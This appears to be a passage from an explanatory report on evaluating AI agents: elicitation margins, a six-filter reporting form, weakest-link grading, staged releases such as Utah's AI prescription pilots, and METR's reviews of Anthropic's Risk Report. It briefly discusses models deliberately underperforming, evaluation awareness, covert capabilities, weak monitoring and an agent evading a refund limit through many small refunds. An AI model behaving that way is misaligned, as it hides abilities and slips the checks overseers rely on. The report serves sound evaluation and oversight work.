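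The size of the margin is a judgement, because nobody can sample techniques that haven't been invented yet. Gains measured on older models may not apply to a new one, and a model that deliberately underperforms could have abilities that ordinary elicitation doesn't reveal. Evaluators can try to elicit more by searching for effective prompts or training the model to show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can miss an ability by trying the wrong kind of attack, or find behaviour so rare that it would never come up in use.

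A developer should therefore report the margin separately from the confidence interval. Readers can then see that the developer calculated the interval from data but chose the margin of a factor of four, and they can ask what the developer would conclude with a factor of 10.

### Writing a claim that others can check

Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu propose a standard form for reporting sandbox results. The evaluator names the system, the sandbox, the tests run, the measurement method and the uncertainty, and states the deployment claim separately. Six kinds of assumption, or "filters", connect the result to the claim. The table applies these filters to an imaginary agent that handles refunds.

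| Filter | What the evaluator must state | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Which parts of the real setting the sandbox reproduces | The refund software is real, but the customers and payments are simulated |
| Coverage | Which situations and attackers the test included | 3,000 requests based on last month's, with no organised fraud |
| Observability | What the logs can and can't show | They record every tool call, but not whether the customer had lied |
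| Containment | What limited the harm during the test | The agent had no access to real money |
| Transfer | Why the result should hold in deployment | The agent also handled 200 real requests with staff approving each decision |
| Governance | Who can review the evidence and how it affects the decision | An outside reviewer can read the logs, and the head of payments decides |

If the agent never exceeded its refund limit in the 3,000 simulated requests, the evaluator can report a rate below 0.1% in this sandbox, with 95% confidence. That figure applies to deployment only if simulated and real customers affect the agent in the same way. If the agent didn't exceed the limit in the 200 real requests either, the evaluator can report a rate below 1.5% in deployment without assuming this, provided those requests are a random sample of future ones. A careful report would give both figures.

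The evaluator should attach to the results the list of differences from deployment, noting whether each difference is in the inputs or the surroundings and including any evidence of how large an error it causes. For the refund agent, the absence of fraudsters probably makes the test results too favourable by an unknown amount. It is better to record the size as "unknown" than to omit the entry, because a manager can then decide whether to limit refunds until someone has tested for fraud.

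Singh and colleagues also propose a weakest-link rule. They grade each necessary kind of evidence as strong, moderate, weak or absent, and the deployment claim can't receive a higher grade than the worst of them:

grade of claim = minimum grade of the necessary evidence.

One of their worked examples is an agent that does well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two benchmarks with simulated websites and tools. Such tests can have strong logs and repeatability. But if nobody has tested whether permission controls would contain the agent on real accounts, the evidence that it is safe to use there is graded "absent". Running more benchmark tasks would not change that grade. The results still support the narrower claim that the agent can complete these tasks with these simulated tools.

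The rule prevents a lot of good evidence from hiding a missing piece, but the resulting grade is not a probability of safety. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades by judgement and ran no new experiments. People can also disagree about which evidence is necessary, and a developer could improve its grade by leaving an awkward item out of the necessary evidence.

Sometimes the best response to a weak grade is to change the system. If the payment software rejects any refund above $50, the company doesn't need to know much about the agent's behaviour to claim that no single refund will exceed $50. It still needs evidence that the software enforces the limit and that the agent can't alter it or get around it by issuing many small refunds.

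### Releasing in stages

A small, supervised release provides data on real inputs and surroundings, which a sandbox lacks. In 2026, Utah began letting AI systems issue some prescriptions this way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. In October, the state added three more pilots, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). One lets an AI system from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne.

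*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the three stages of the Nolla pilot. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake.

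The first stage is informative because the patients are real and a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches them. But if there were no serious errors in 100 patients, the error rate could still be 3%, and after 500 it could still be 0.6%. Later sampling finds rare errors slowly. In the Doctronic pilot, physicians eventually check about 10% of prescriptions at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If one prescription in 1,000 were harmful, every 10,000 issued would include about ten harmful ones, and on average physicians would find one while the other nine went unchecked.

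Doctronic's early results also show how hard it is to compare a test with real use. Before the launch, the company said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, 97% of the recommendations had been judged appropriate by at least one physician.

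The drop from 99% to 91% is an imperfect measure of the extrapolation gap, because agreeing with a treatment plan is different from approving a renewal. The sample was also small. The physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed an error caused by a question it never asked.

A patient count determines when supervision loosens, but regulators must also specify which results would halt the release. A single death might justify an immediate halt, whatever the overall error rate. Suppose regulators want 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of prescriptions are seriously wrong. They need about 300 reviewed cases if none has a serious error, about 475 if one does, and about 630 if two do. They should choose the number of cases before starting, because if they check after every patient and expand as soon as the results look good enough, the true confidence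 will be lower than 95%.

Developers can use the same staged approach for other agents, for example by requiring approval for every payment at first and later only for large ones. Singh and colleagues recommend stating at each stage which new assumption it will test and which controls will limit the harm if that assumption is wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability seen so far, which could warn developers of a failure before it happens. Staged release is least useful against attackers who wait for the final stage and against harms too serious to risk even once.

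### What METR found insufficient

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole company. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low and supports this with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Others concern the chance of undetected misalignment and how well safeguards would limit the harm. The report also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow.

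In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

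That last criticism is serious because a reassuring result means little if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose a set of tests gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. Someone who was 50% confident that a model was safe before the tests should be only 53% confident after seeing that result.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In Singh and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of observability. Outsiders could not have found it because governance decisions determined what they could read. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

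A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities may not hold for the next model. A developer that relies on such a conclusion should say which capability result would invalidate it, and repeat the tests before giving a stronger model the same access.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). The section concerns models that could speed up AI research itself. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data, and could redact only non-public information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But even with this access, it could not say for certain whether the models were still below Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. Like an elicitation margin, such a threshold is meant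 to give a company time to act before an ability becomes dangerous.
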